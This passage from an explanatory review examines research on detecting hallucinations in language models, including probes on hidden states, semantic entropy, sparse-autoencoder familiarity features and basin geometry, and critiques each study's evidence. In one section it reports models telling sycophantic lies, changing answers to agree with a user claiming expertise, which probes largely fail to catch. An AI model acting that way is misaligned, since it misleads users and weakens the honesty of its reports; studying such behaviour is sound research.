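| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

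The gradient score did best in every comparison, by a wide margin on SQuAD but by almost nothing in the last row. Surprisingly, semantic entropy also did better than chance. If all the samples for each question had agreed, the discrete version would have been zero for every question and its AUROC would have been 0.5. The answers must therefore have varied somewhat, so the model repeated some of these errors less consistently than the name implies.

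In a separate check, the researchers measured sharpness directly. It correlated strongly with the gradient score (r = 0.855) and was on average 2.5 times greater for stubborn errors than for facts.

The proof behind the score, which links gradients to sharpness, assumes that the gradient is zero for the undisturbed question, but the score would then be zero too. In practice, the gradient shrinks as the probability of the model's answer approaches 1, so the score may partly measure token probability. A fair test would compare right and wrong answers with equal probabilities. The paper also describes the variation across noise levels as under 2 percent, but the AUROC for Llama-2 on SQuAD ranges from 0.69 to 0.80.

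Even if the score does measure sharpness, a sharp answer can be true. The researchers warn that the method could flag a correct answer as a hallucination if the model has memorised a rare fact from very few examples.

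## What hidden states record about an answer

Training a probe on the model's hidden states is another way to look for errors that persist across resampling. Probes often detect wrong answers better than output probabilities do, and some researchers conclude that models internally distinguish true from false. But a probe could also succeed by detecting uncertainty or how much the model has learned about the person or place in the question. Neither signal would reveal the error if a model confidently named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a country that appears thousands of times in its training data.

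### How researchers train and test a probe

Most probes are logistic regressions. A researcher asks a model a large number of questions, marks each answer as right or wrong, and saves the hidden state h from one layer at one token. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives the answer an 88 percent chance of being right. If it is −1, the chance is 27 percent. The weights w define a direction in hidden-state space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. The language model itself doesn't change.

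The researcher then computes the AUROC on questions that the probe hasn't seen in any version.

A probe's high score shows that the information is available in the hidden state, but the model may never use it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked a question with a one-word answer, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Although the question didn't concern the other objects, linear probes could also read their colours and number from the hidden states, with near-perfect accuracy for most properties.

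### What probes find in true and false answers

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a classifier could separate true from false statements using a model's hidden states, including statements the model had generated itself. Marks and Tegmark later averaged the hidden states for true statements and for false ones, and found that the direction from one average to the other separated the two kinds of statement as well as a trained probe did, or better. They supplied the statements themselves, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model generates a falsehood.

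Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had models write free-form answers under greedy decoding and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. They found that how well a probe can tell whether an answer is correct depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", which they call the exact answer. The table compares probes at different tokens with the best method based on output scores, which takes the lowest token score within the exact answer.

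| AUROC | Mistral-7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The probe outperforms the output scores by 0.04 to 0.21, though some of that lead may come from training on labelled answers. The second row shows that hidden states partly predict an error before the model has written anything.

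Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 more answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1 and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. A probe on the hidden states of the greedy answer could identify questions where the model was guessing, giving more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. It was much worse at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, so these repeated errors are hard to tell apart from other cases.

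In another test, the probe chose one answer from the 30 samples. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of question on which the model had no preference for the right answer. Taking the most frequent answer is a weak baseline here, because it must fail on questions selected for a frequent wrong answer. The probe can't help if none of the 30 answers is right.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how simple the signal is. They tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, which pairs correct answers with popular misconceptions. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. The researchers then compressed the hidden states, which have at least 768 dimensions, and found that between two and eight dimensions worked best. Within this small space, they only needed the average position of correct answers, μ_c, and of incorrect ones, μ_i.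 An answer at position x gets the score

exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / (exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖))

so an answer at distance 1 from the correct average and 3 from the incorrect one scores 0.88. This rule came within 0.02 of the trained probe's AUROC. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90 percent of the full result.

To test whether the direction affects what a model writes, the researchers also added it to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B during generation. Pushing towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 percent, and pushing equally hard the other way raised it to 61 percent. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The direction has some influence, but most of the errors remained even under the strongest push. When the researchers erased the direction, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5, but that is nearly guaranteed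 for a linear probe and doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly.

An earlier abstract of *The Confidence Manifold*, covering nine models, concluded that the models' internal states contain a correctness signal that doesn't show up in their output. The later version limits this claim to misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, the probe for Qwen2-7B scored 0.94, while semantic entropy scored 0.58 and P(True), which asks the model whether an answer is true, scored 0.64. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the distance rule scored 0.91 to 0.97, so asking the model worked about as well as reading its hidden states.

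The comparison with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA is also less fair than it looks. If researchers compute semantic entropy from the question alone, it has the same value for both answers in a pair and can't distinguish them, whereas a probe reads each supplied answer.

### Predicting disagreement before any answer exists

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes on uncertainty instead of correctness:

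1. The model answers a question under greedy decoding, and the researchers save a hidden state.
2. They sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute the semantic entropy.
3. They label the entropy as high or low, using the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
4. They train a logistic regression to predict this label from the saved hidden state.

For example, if six questions had entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, the threshold would fall between 0.5 and 1.8. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the right answers, and the trained probe needs only one hidden state to assess a new question.

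The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had generated any tokens. One of the best scores was on a set of biomedical questions, because many of them called for a yes or no. Those answers allow few different meanings, so a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising that type of question.

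A second experiment makes this explanation less likely for the trivia questions. For each question, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

These results connect the two accounts. The new finding is that a simple linear formula can extract much of the information, which had to be in the hidden states in some form. A probe on hidden states may therefore measure the same kind of uncertainty that sampling reveals. If so, it would also miss wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, as semantic entropy does.

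### Whether probes work on new data

If probes detect truth, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on others. Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes with accuracy probes, which learn from right and wrong answers. On familiar datasets, both detected wrong answers about equally well. On a dataset left out of training, the entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 2 to 11 points of AUROC. Sampling ten answers detected wrong answers better than either kind of probe.

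Orgad and colleagues tested accuracy probes on every pairing of ten datasets and found that most scores were above 0.5. But they counted any score below 0.5 as the same distance above it, so 0.39 would count as 0.61 and no score could be worse than chance. More importantly, the transferred probes rarely beat the output scores alone. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Together with Kossen and colleagues' result, this suggests that much of what carries over between datasets is uncertainty.

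Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA, and these averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval the probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. The researchers didn't reverse these low scores, which means that the probes often ranked false answers above true ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, but this is weak evidence of a truth signal, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that wording alone is enough to score 0.98 on that dataset.

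Training the probe on several datasets at once raised its average score on a left-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Scores for the GPT-2 models barely improved. Qwen2-7B averaged 0.91, slightly below the 0.93 to 0.95 that P(True) reached on the same three datasets without a probe.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred better across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Post-training may contribute to this failure, since probes trained on four of the five subjects scored 0.74 on such lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

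A probe trained on all these kinds of data together worked on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones. Joint training can't fully establish this, because if one direction detects false statements about science and an unrelated one detects sycophancy, their sum can detect both. When Ying and colleagues steered the model, the narrow directions raised its confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly lowered its performance. The general direction may therefore be readable from the model but play little part in its answers.

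Other recent results are just as uneven. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read a finished text and trains probes on that model's hidden states. Probes trained on one dataset scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, even though the training data included summaries. *FLaG* (2026) uses a detector that allows for several hidden types of error instead of one, and reports that scores on new datasets stay close to those on the original. In *HACK*, probes for errors on known questions lost less than 5 percent when the prompt changed, such as from one persona to another. This is an easier test because the questions came from the same source.

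Probes trained on one model do not work on another. *CHORD* (2026) tested this with three models whose hidden states have the same number of dimensions, and accuracy fell to near chance, including for semantic entropy probes. This is little evidence about whether hidden states record truth or uncertainty, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to store the same information along the same direction.

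### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose that probes mainly detect whether a model is drawing on something it learned about the subject. Their example is Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model can use this association to complete a true sentence about Obama's life in Chicago or to state falsely that he was born there. (He was born in Honolulu. The paper's example of a true sentence says he studied in Chicago, but he taught there and took his degrees elsewhere.) When the model names Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, it has no such association to draw on.

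To test the idea, the researchers asked two small open models for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, an online database. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling played no part. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the distribution over next tokens changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated.

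| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Total | 12,293 | 12,293 |

Associated errors made up 16 percent of LLaMA's wrong answers and 14 percent of Mistral's. The proportion depends heavily on how well known the person asked about is. For the least popular group, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, LLaMA's answers were 5 percent correct, 1 percent associated errors and 94 percent unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Associated errors were therefore about 1 percent of the mistakes about obscure people but 29 percent of those about famous people, whom users probably ask about more often.

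The hidden states differed as the researchers had predicted. By layer 25, the final-token states for different unassociated errors were still fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The average was about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because information about each person had pushed the states in different directions. The output probabilities were also more concentrated for these two groups.

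Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each class. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
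| Probe on the final token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In LLaMA, page visits predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as hidden states did. A probe could score highly on these questions just by detecting that the model has little information about the person. All detectors, including probes trained specifically on associated errors, did much worse on those errors.

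A high average score therefore doesn't show that hidden states encode whether a statement is true. Suppose one detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on LLaMA's unassociated errors and 0.69 on the associated ones. With this dataset's mix of errors, its overall AUROC would be about 0.89, even though it would often classify false statements about famous people as true.

Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They compared all the correct answers with only those errors that depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. A concentrated distribution usually has more room to change when information goes missing, so this rule probably selected confident errors, which would help explain why answer probability fails to detect them. The researchers have partly independent evidence, because disturbing the hidden states of the subject or the final token had similar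 effects on correct answers and associated errors.

The score of 0.69 still slightly favours the representation account. Answer probability was useless for detecting LLaMA's associated errors, so the probe must have used other information, which makes this test close to the entropy-matched comparison described earlier. But that information may not be about truth. If models get birth dates right more often than spouses, for example, the probe could have improved its score by detecting the type of question.

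The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained one version to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It refused 82 percent of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. A second version, trained on associated errors, refused only 33 percent of new questions of that type.

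These results seem to contradict those of Cho and colleagues, whose probes worked well even on popular misconceptions, but the two studies tested different kinds of answers. Cho and colleagues supplied a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe read the hidden state after each. The probe may distinguish them because the model has also learned something about the right answer, or because misconceptions share a certain style. They checked for the effects of length and rewording but left model-written answers to future work. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, as in ordinary use, the model produced its own answer, and the probe had no correct alternative to compare it with. Orgad and colleagues also used the models' own answers, and their low scores for repeatable errors agree with those of Cheang and colleagues. Both studies used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters,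 and Cheang and colleagues asked only for short facts about people.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked directly for a representation of familiarity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction, or feature, is active for only some inputs, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

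The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones. Some features distinguished known names from unknown ones in all four categories. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the incorrect film title "20 Angry Men".

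The features also affected the models' behavior. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself, so it could have had unnatural effects. A better test was to alter the weights so that the model could no longer write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the unmodified model relies on this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

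The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, the same route that Cheang and colleagues blocked. Both experiments suggest that models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names before they produce an answer. But a model can recognise Obama's name and know a great deal about him, yet still lack or fail to retrieve a particular fact such as his place of birth.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for known entities suppress the model's default tendency to decline the question. A familiar name could therefore lead the model to answer even if it lacks the requested fact.

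The researchers found such mechanisms by replacing parts of the model with more interpretable features and tracing how these influence one another. They then changed groups of features in the original model to check that its output changed as predicted. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. Their work shows that such a mechanism can exist, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations the mechanism causes.

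### Concepts activated by meaningless input

A model's internal features can also respond to things that aren't in the input. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave an image model 1.3 million pictures of random noise and trained sparse autoencoders on its hidden states. Many of the resulting features matched recognisable concepts when tested on real photographs. Adding some of them to the model's hidden states also changed how it labelled a neutral picture.

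In a text experiment, the team shuffled the words of ordinary passages and counted the active features in a small language model. Passages with single words shuffled activated up to 81 more features on average than the originals, and moving longer phrases had less effect. The researchers interpret this as the model imposing familiar concepts on input that lacks structure. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoders, trained on normal text, needed more features to describe unusual hidden states.

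In one test, Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content that the article didn't support. A linear model using only the features that the prompt had activated explained 27 percent of the variation in these scores on new articles. It also correctly predicted, 73 percent of the time, whether a summary would score above the median. Part of the risk was therefore present before the first word of the summary, but the linear model may simply have detected difficult articles.

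The researchers then switched off the ten features most closely linked to hallucination and had Gemma summarise the worst quarter of the articles again. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is better evidence of a cause than the prediction, although switching off ten unrelated features would be a useful control. The team had selected these articles for their high scores, so if the summaries involved any random sampling, some of the drop would have happened without the intervention.

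## Hallucination as a matter of regions in hidden-state space

Probes use a direction in hidden-state space to separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, look for regions. They propose that every fact a model has learned has a basin, a region towards which the hidden state moves when the model is prompted for that fact, much as rain falling anywhere in a river basin drains to the same river. A fact the model never learned has no basin, so the hidden state ends up far from all of them. The final layer still turns that state into probabilities, and may assign a high probability to one wrong answer.

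The view that hallucination depends on which region of hidden-state space the model's state falls in is the most ambitious form of the representation account. It explains how an invented answer can look as certain as a remembered one, and it offers a way to tell them apart before the model generates any text.

### A model that learned 1,600 codes

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on invented facts, so they knew which ones the model had learned. They assigned random five-digit codes to 1,600 identifiers, from E000000 to E001599, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to recall them. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. They then asked the model for the codes of learned identifiers and of new ones, for which any code would be made up. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the errors.

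With a single question template, the model recalled every code in that wording and almost none in any other. The main results come from an adapter trained on 53 templates, with paraphrases and irrelevant opening sentences mixed in, which recalled the codes in any wording. Without an adapter, the original model correctly declined to give codes for unknown identifiers. With one, it confidently made them up. (The paper states in one place that the training data included no refusals and in another that it included 1,000.)

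To locate the basins, the researchers averaged each learned identifier's final-layer hidden states over several wordings of the question. This average, mᵢ, is the basin's centre. For a new question, they took the hidden state h just before the first digit and calculated two numbers:

margin: δ = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

gap: δ₂ − δ

The margin is the distance to the nearest centre, and a small margin suggests that the model has learned the fact. This margin is unrelated to the logit margin. The distance to the second nearest centre is δ₂.

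Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and the model has learned two codes. Centre A is at (6, 0) and its code starts with 7. Centre B is at (−6, 0) and its code starts with 3. Suppose also that the logit for 7 minus the logit for 3 equals the first coordinate of the hidden state h.

| Situation | Hidden state | Margin | Gap | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fact | (6, 1) | 1 | 11.0 | 99.8% |
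| Missing basin | (6, 8) | 8 | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| Competing basins | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 88.1% |

The first two states produce identical probabilities, so entropy can't distinguish them, but the second is much further from anything the model has learned. In the third row, the model has learned code A, but something in the prompt pulls the state towards B.

The full list of logits usually preserves the hidden state's information about the model's knowledge, although entropy does not. Liang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the output layer erases this information.

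### How well margin detected invented codes

The table gives averages for the 450 test questions.

| Question | Number | Correct | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned identifier | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 | 111.4 |
| Learned identifier, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 | 97.3 |
| Learned identifier, different code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 | 39.5 |
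| New identifier | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 | 9.4 |
| New identifier, code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 | 4.1 |

Margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. Both scores are high, but about 13 percent of the invented codes had almost zero entropy. To catch all 100 invented codes in the fourth row, a detector based on entropy would have to reject 99.5 percent of the correct answers in the first row. A detector based on margin would reject none of them, because every correct answer had a margin below 32 and every invented code had a margin above 104. Requiring a detector to catch every error is a harsh test, because the result depends on the single most confident error. Entropy would do far better if a developer could accept missing the 13 percent of invented codes with almost zero entropy.

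The uncertainty account is right about the cause, a missing fact, but it predicts much higher entropy than was measured. The first digit of an unknown random code could be anything from 1 to 9, so a well-calibrated model would have an entropy of 3.17 bits. The average for new identifiers was 0.38 bits.

There is also some evidence that the regions behave like basins. After training with many templates, the model still recalled all its codes correctly when the researchers added random noise about 23 percent as long as the input vectors. With noise at 45 percent of the vectors' length, about 6 percent of answers were wrong, and at 90 percent nearly all were. After training with one template, about 91 percent of answers were wrong at the 45 percent noise level.

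The idea that hallucination means a missing basin fits the evidence less well. In one analysis of 60 questions about new identifiers, followed digit by digit, the hidden state moved into the basin of a learned fact in 31 cases and never settled in the other 29. About half of these hallucinations therefore involved the wrong basin rather than the lack of a nearby one. The states that entered a basin had lower entropy than those that never settled (0.16 compared with 0.44). In a separate analysis of 100 questions, based only on the first digit, just nine states were heading for a basin, usually that of a similar identifier, such as E001050 for E002050.

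The invented codes matched a learned code 17 to 21 times more often than expected by chance, but only about 16 percent of these matches were to the code of the nearest basin. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the output layer's bias towards codes from training. The position of the hidden state therefore indicated that the model was inventing a code, but rarely which one.

### Conflicts and missing basins for known facts

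Margin works poorly when the model has learned one code but the prompt supplies another. Its AUROC was below 0.75, because the nearest basin was still the identifier's own in 96 percent of cases. The model got the first digit of the learned code right about 77 percent of the time, but accuracy fell almost to chance by the fifth digit while entropy stayed flat. Margin is measured before the first digit, so it can't detect a conflict that develops later.

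Learned facts can also compete with each other. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that asks for a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was not associated with the All-Stars. Of the two choices, Rod Stewart fits and Eric Clapton does not, but the model picks Clapton. The researchers suggest that it associates the label more strongly with Clapton. Across many such questions, 19.3 percent of keyword pairs pulled towards opposite answers when the model was wrong, compared with 13.7 percent when it was right. In such cases the model may have learned the facts it needs, so distance from stored facts would give little warning of an error.

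A model can also recall facts perfectly without forming separate basins. With one template and 1,600 codes, the adapter recalled every code in the training wording, but margin had an AUROC of only 0.434, compared with 0.948 for 25 codes. A large margin therefore does not prove that a fact is missing.

How well margin separates learned from new identifiers also depends on the layer. With another adapter, the separation was perfect at layers 29 and 30, but the AUROC was only about 0.73 at the final layer, the one used in the main experiment.

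### Does margin work on real facts?

Liang and colleagues also tested the original model, without an adapter, on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It got 149 right. The AUROC was 1.000 for margin, 0.622 for entropy and 0.809 for a probe on the full hidden state. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.858 for margin and 0.656 for entropy.

These comparisons have a serious flaw. The researchers built a centre for each question the model had answered correctly, using three wordings of that question. They therefore compared each correct answer with its own question's centre, but each wrong answer with a different question's centre.

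The perfect score may mean only that rewordings of a question have similar hidden states. Suppose someone labelled the 196 questions "right" or "wrong" by tossing a coin, then built centres only for the "right" ones. Margin would still separate the two groups perfectly, as long as two wordings of a question about France are closer together than questions about France and Palau. This objection applies less to the experiment with codes, because the separation disappeared when the model learned the codes from a single template.

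The flaw matters less when the centres come from other facts, but the results are then poor. With centres built only from capitals, margin had an AUROC of 0.171 on languages and 0.528 on continents. Pooling the two sets gave 0.849, which must come largely from distinguishing language questions from continent questions. The researchers then trained a small network on capitals to estimate margin directly from the hidden state. It scored 1.000 on languages and 0.620 on continents, but entropy did almost as well, scoring 1.000 and 0.512. On TruthfulQA, centres built from capitals scored 0.476, no better than guessing.

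Even a fair version of the test might measure familiarity rather than truth. If a model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it presumably has a basin for that falsehood. A researcher could make the answer look distant by leaving Sydney out of the centres, but would already have to know that the answer is false. Liang and colleagues accept this limit for misconceptions, which they attribute to well-formed but misleading basins. The limit also fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors driven by learned associations have hidden states much like those of correct answers.

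Other distance-based detectors have done badly. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 detectors on four tasks with three older open models. Two detectors that measure how far a hidden state lies from a reference distribution ranked among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations. The researchers suggest that false answers need not have unusual hidden states, since the same model produces both true and false answers. This tests margin only indirectly, because these detectors use one broad distribution instead of a centre for each fact.

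### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues also studied how the share of confident errors changes with model size. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its output entropy was below 0.1 nats, and proposed a formula for the share of wrong answers, C, that meet this condition:

C = exp(−c / Δ̄)

Δ̄ is the average gap between the top two logits on wrong answers, and c is a constant. An entropy below 0.1 requires a logit gap of roughly 5, and the gaps for different questions approximately follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution with mean Δ̄, the share above 5 is exp(−5/Δ̄). Fitting the formula to data gave a c of about 5.9, slightly higher than 5.

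For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, Δ̄ is 3.01, so the fitted formula gives a share of 14 percent. The measured share is about 20 percent. The fit has an r² of 0.88 across 21 combinations of 12 models, with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of factual questions.

A good fit is unsurprising, because C counts the large gaps and Δ̄ is the average of the same gaps. The formula also has no term for basins or margin, so it would hold equally well if basins didn't exist.

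The gaps tend to grow with model size. On NQ-Open, the share of confident errors rose from 0.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 27.1 percent for the largest. But size isn't the only factor, since SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, had almost no confident errors, and Falcon3-10B had a smaller share than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The largest Qwen model got 65.9 percent of the NQ-Open questions wrong, so about 18 percent of all its answers were both wrong and confident. An entropy below 0.1 means the top token has a probability of at least 98 percent. If these were probabilities of complete answers, a calibrated model could make such errors on at most about 2 percent of questions. Part of the excess may arise because a model can be sure that a name starts with "San" but unsure of the rest, and any correct answers marked wrong would add to it. Still, the excess is large enough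 to suggest real overconfidence.

Liang and colleagues say that margin becomes more useful as models grow. Their direct evidence comes from a toy network trained on 500 associations. As its width rose from 16 to 256 units, the ratio between the margins of new and learned items grew from 1.2 to 153, and the share of confident errors rose from 52 to 99 percent. But the network's accuracy fell from 90 to 55 percent over the same range, whereas larger language models usually know more.

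### Basins around uninformative prompts

For Liang and colleagues, a hallucinating state is typically outside every basin, but *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) describes it as stuck inside one. Cherukuri and Varshney locate this basin by averaging the hidden states for 1,000 prompts that contain hardly any information, such as an empty string, "The" or "Hello". A hidden state near this average depends little on the question, so the model writes something fluent that isn't based on it.

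They argue that the layers can trap a state there. Let μ be the reference average at one layer and μ′ the average at the next. A layer f is contractive near μ if

‖f(h) − μ′‖ ≤ α‖h − μ‖, with α < 1

If α is 0.8 at every layer, a state that enters the basin 10 units from the reference will be within 1.1 units of it after ten layers. Information about the question would shrink along with the distance.

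The conclusion follows if the layers are contractive, but the argument for contraction is weak. It assumes that attention is spread almost evenly over the tokens and that each layer normalises its result after adding the attention and neural network steps. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments normalise the inputs to these steps instead. The formula for α is

α = L_N(1 + L_A + L_F)

where L_A and L_F limit how much the attention and neural network steps can stretch a difference between two states, and L_N does the same for normalisation. If L_A is 0.3 and L_F is 0.5, α is below 1 only if L_N is below 0.56. The proof assumes merely that L_N is below 1, then claims that a suitable choice of basin radius and attention threshold brings α below 1. That doesn't follow.

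Measurements of other models also give reason for doubt. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) followed the Pythia models through training and found that individual layers became more sensitive to small disturbances, although the network as a whole amplified them only moderately. Cherukuri and Varshney need layers to contract only near the reference state. Layers might still do so, but Cherukuri and Varshney would have to measure it.

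They also predict that the geometry depends on the task. Questions with one right answer should produce a clear basin, while summaries and popular misconceptions should not. The table gives the AUROC of a detector based on distances between hidden states, at the best layer for each model.

| Dataset | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, multi-step questions | 0.91–1.00 | – | – |
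| HaluEval, questions | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| FEVER, factual claims | 0.52–0.73 | – | – |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.51–0.68 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The small models mostly fit the prediction, but the two larger ones reverse it, with much better results on misconceptions than on simple questions. The perfect scores on MuSiQue also came from layers 1 and 3, before the models had done much processing. The prompts contained the true or false answer, so the detector may have picked up differences in wording, a known problem with HaluEval.

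More importantly, the detector doesn't test the theory's main claim, that hallucinated states lie near the average state for uninformative prompts. It uses labelled examples to compare a state's distance from the average factual state with its distance from the average hallucinated state, so it can succeed even if hallucinated states are nowhere near the average for uninformative prompts.

The steering experiments have a similar weakness. Cherukuri and Varshney pushed factual states towards the hallucinated average during generation and report that this raised the probability of hallucination more than random directions did. They also report fewer hallucinations when they pushed states the other way, with a strength that depended on how far the states were from the basin and how fast they were approaching it. But these probabilities come from a classifier that reads hidden states, so moving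 a state towards the hallucinated average will tend to raise the classifier's score even if the text remains true. The interventions during generation also used only five prompts. When Cho and colleagues counted actual errors, a comparable push towards correct answers removed only a few.

### Wrong details within the right topic

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marín (2026) studies the geometry of finished text. A separate embedding model converts each question and answer into vectors that represent their meaning, so the method needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. Marín distinguishes answers that ignore a supplied document, answers that invent foreign content such as a fictional institution, and answers that get a detail wrong within the right topic.

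To detect invented content, Marín takes the direction from the question's vector to the answer's and compares it with the average direction for verified answers. If the average direction is (0, 1), an answer whose direction is (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8, and one whose direction is (1, 0) scores 0. A low score suggests invented content. The method's AUROC was 0.958 on 142 false answers written for the study, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on three independent datasets.

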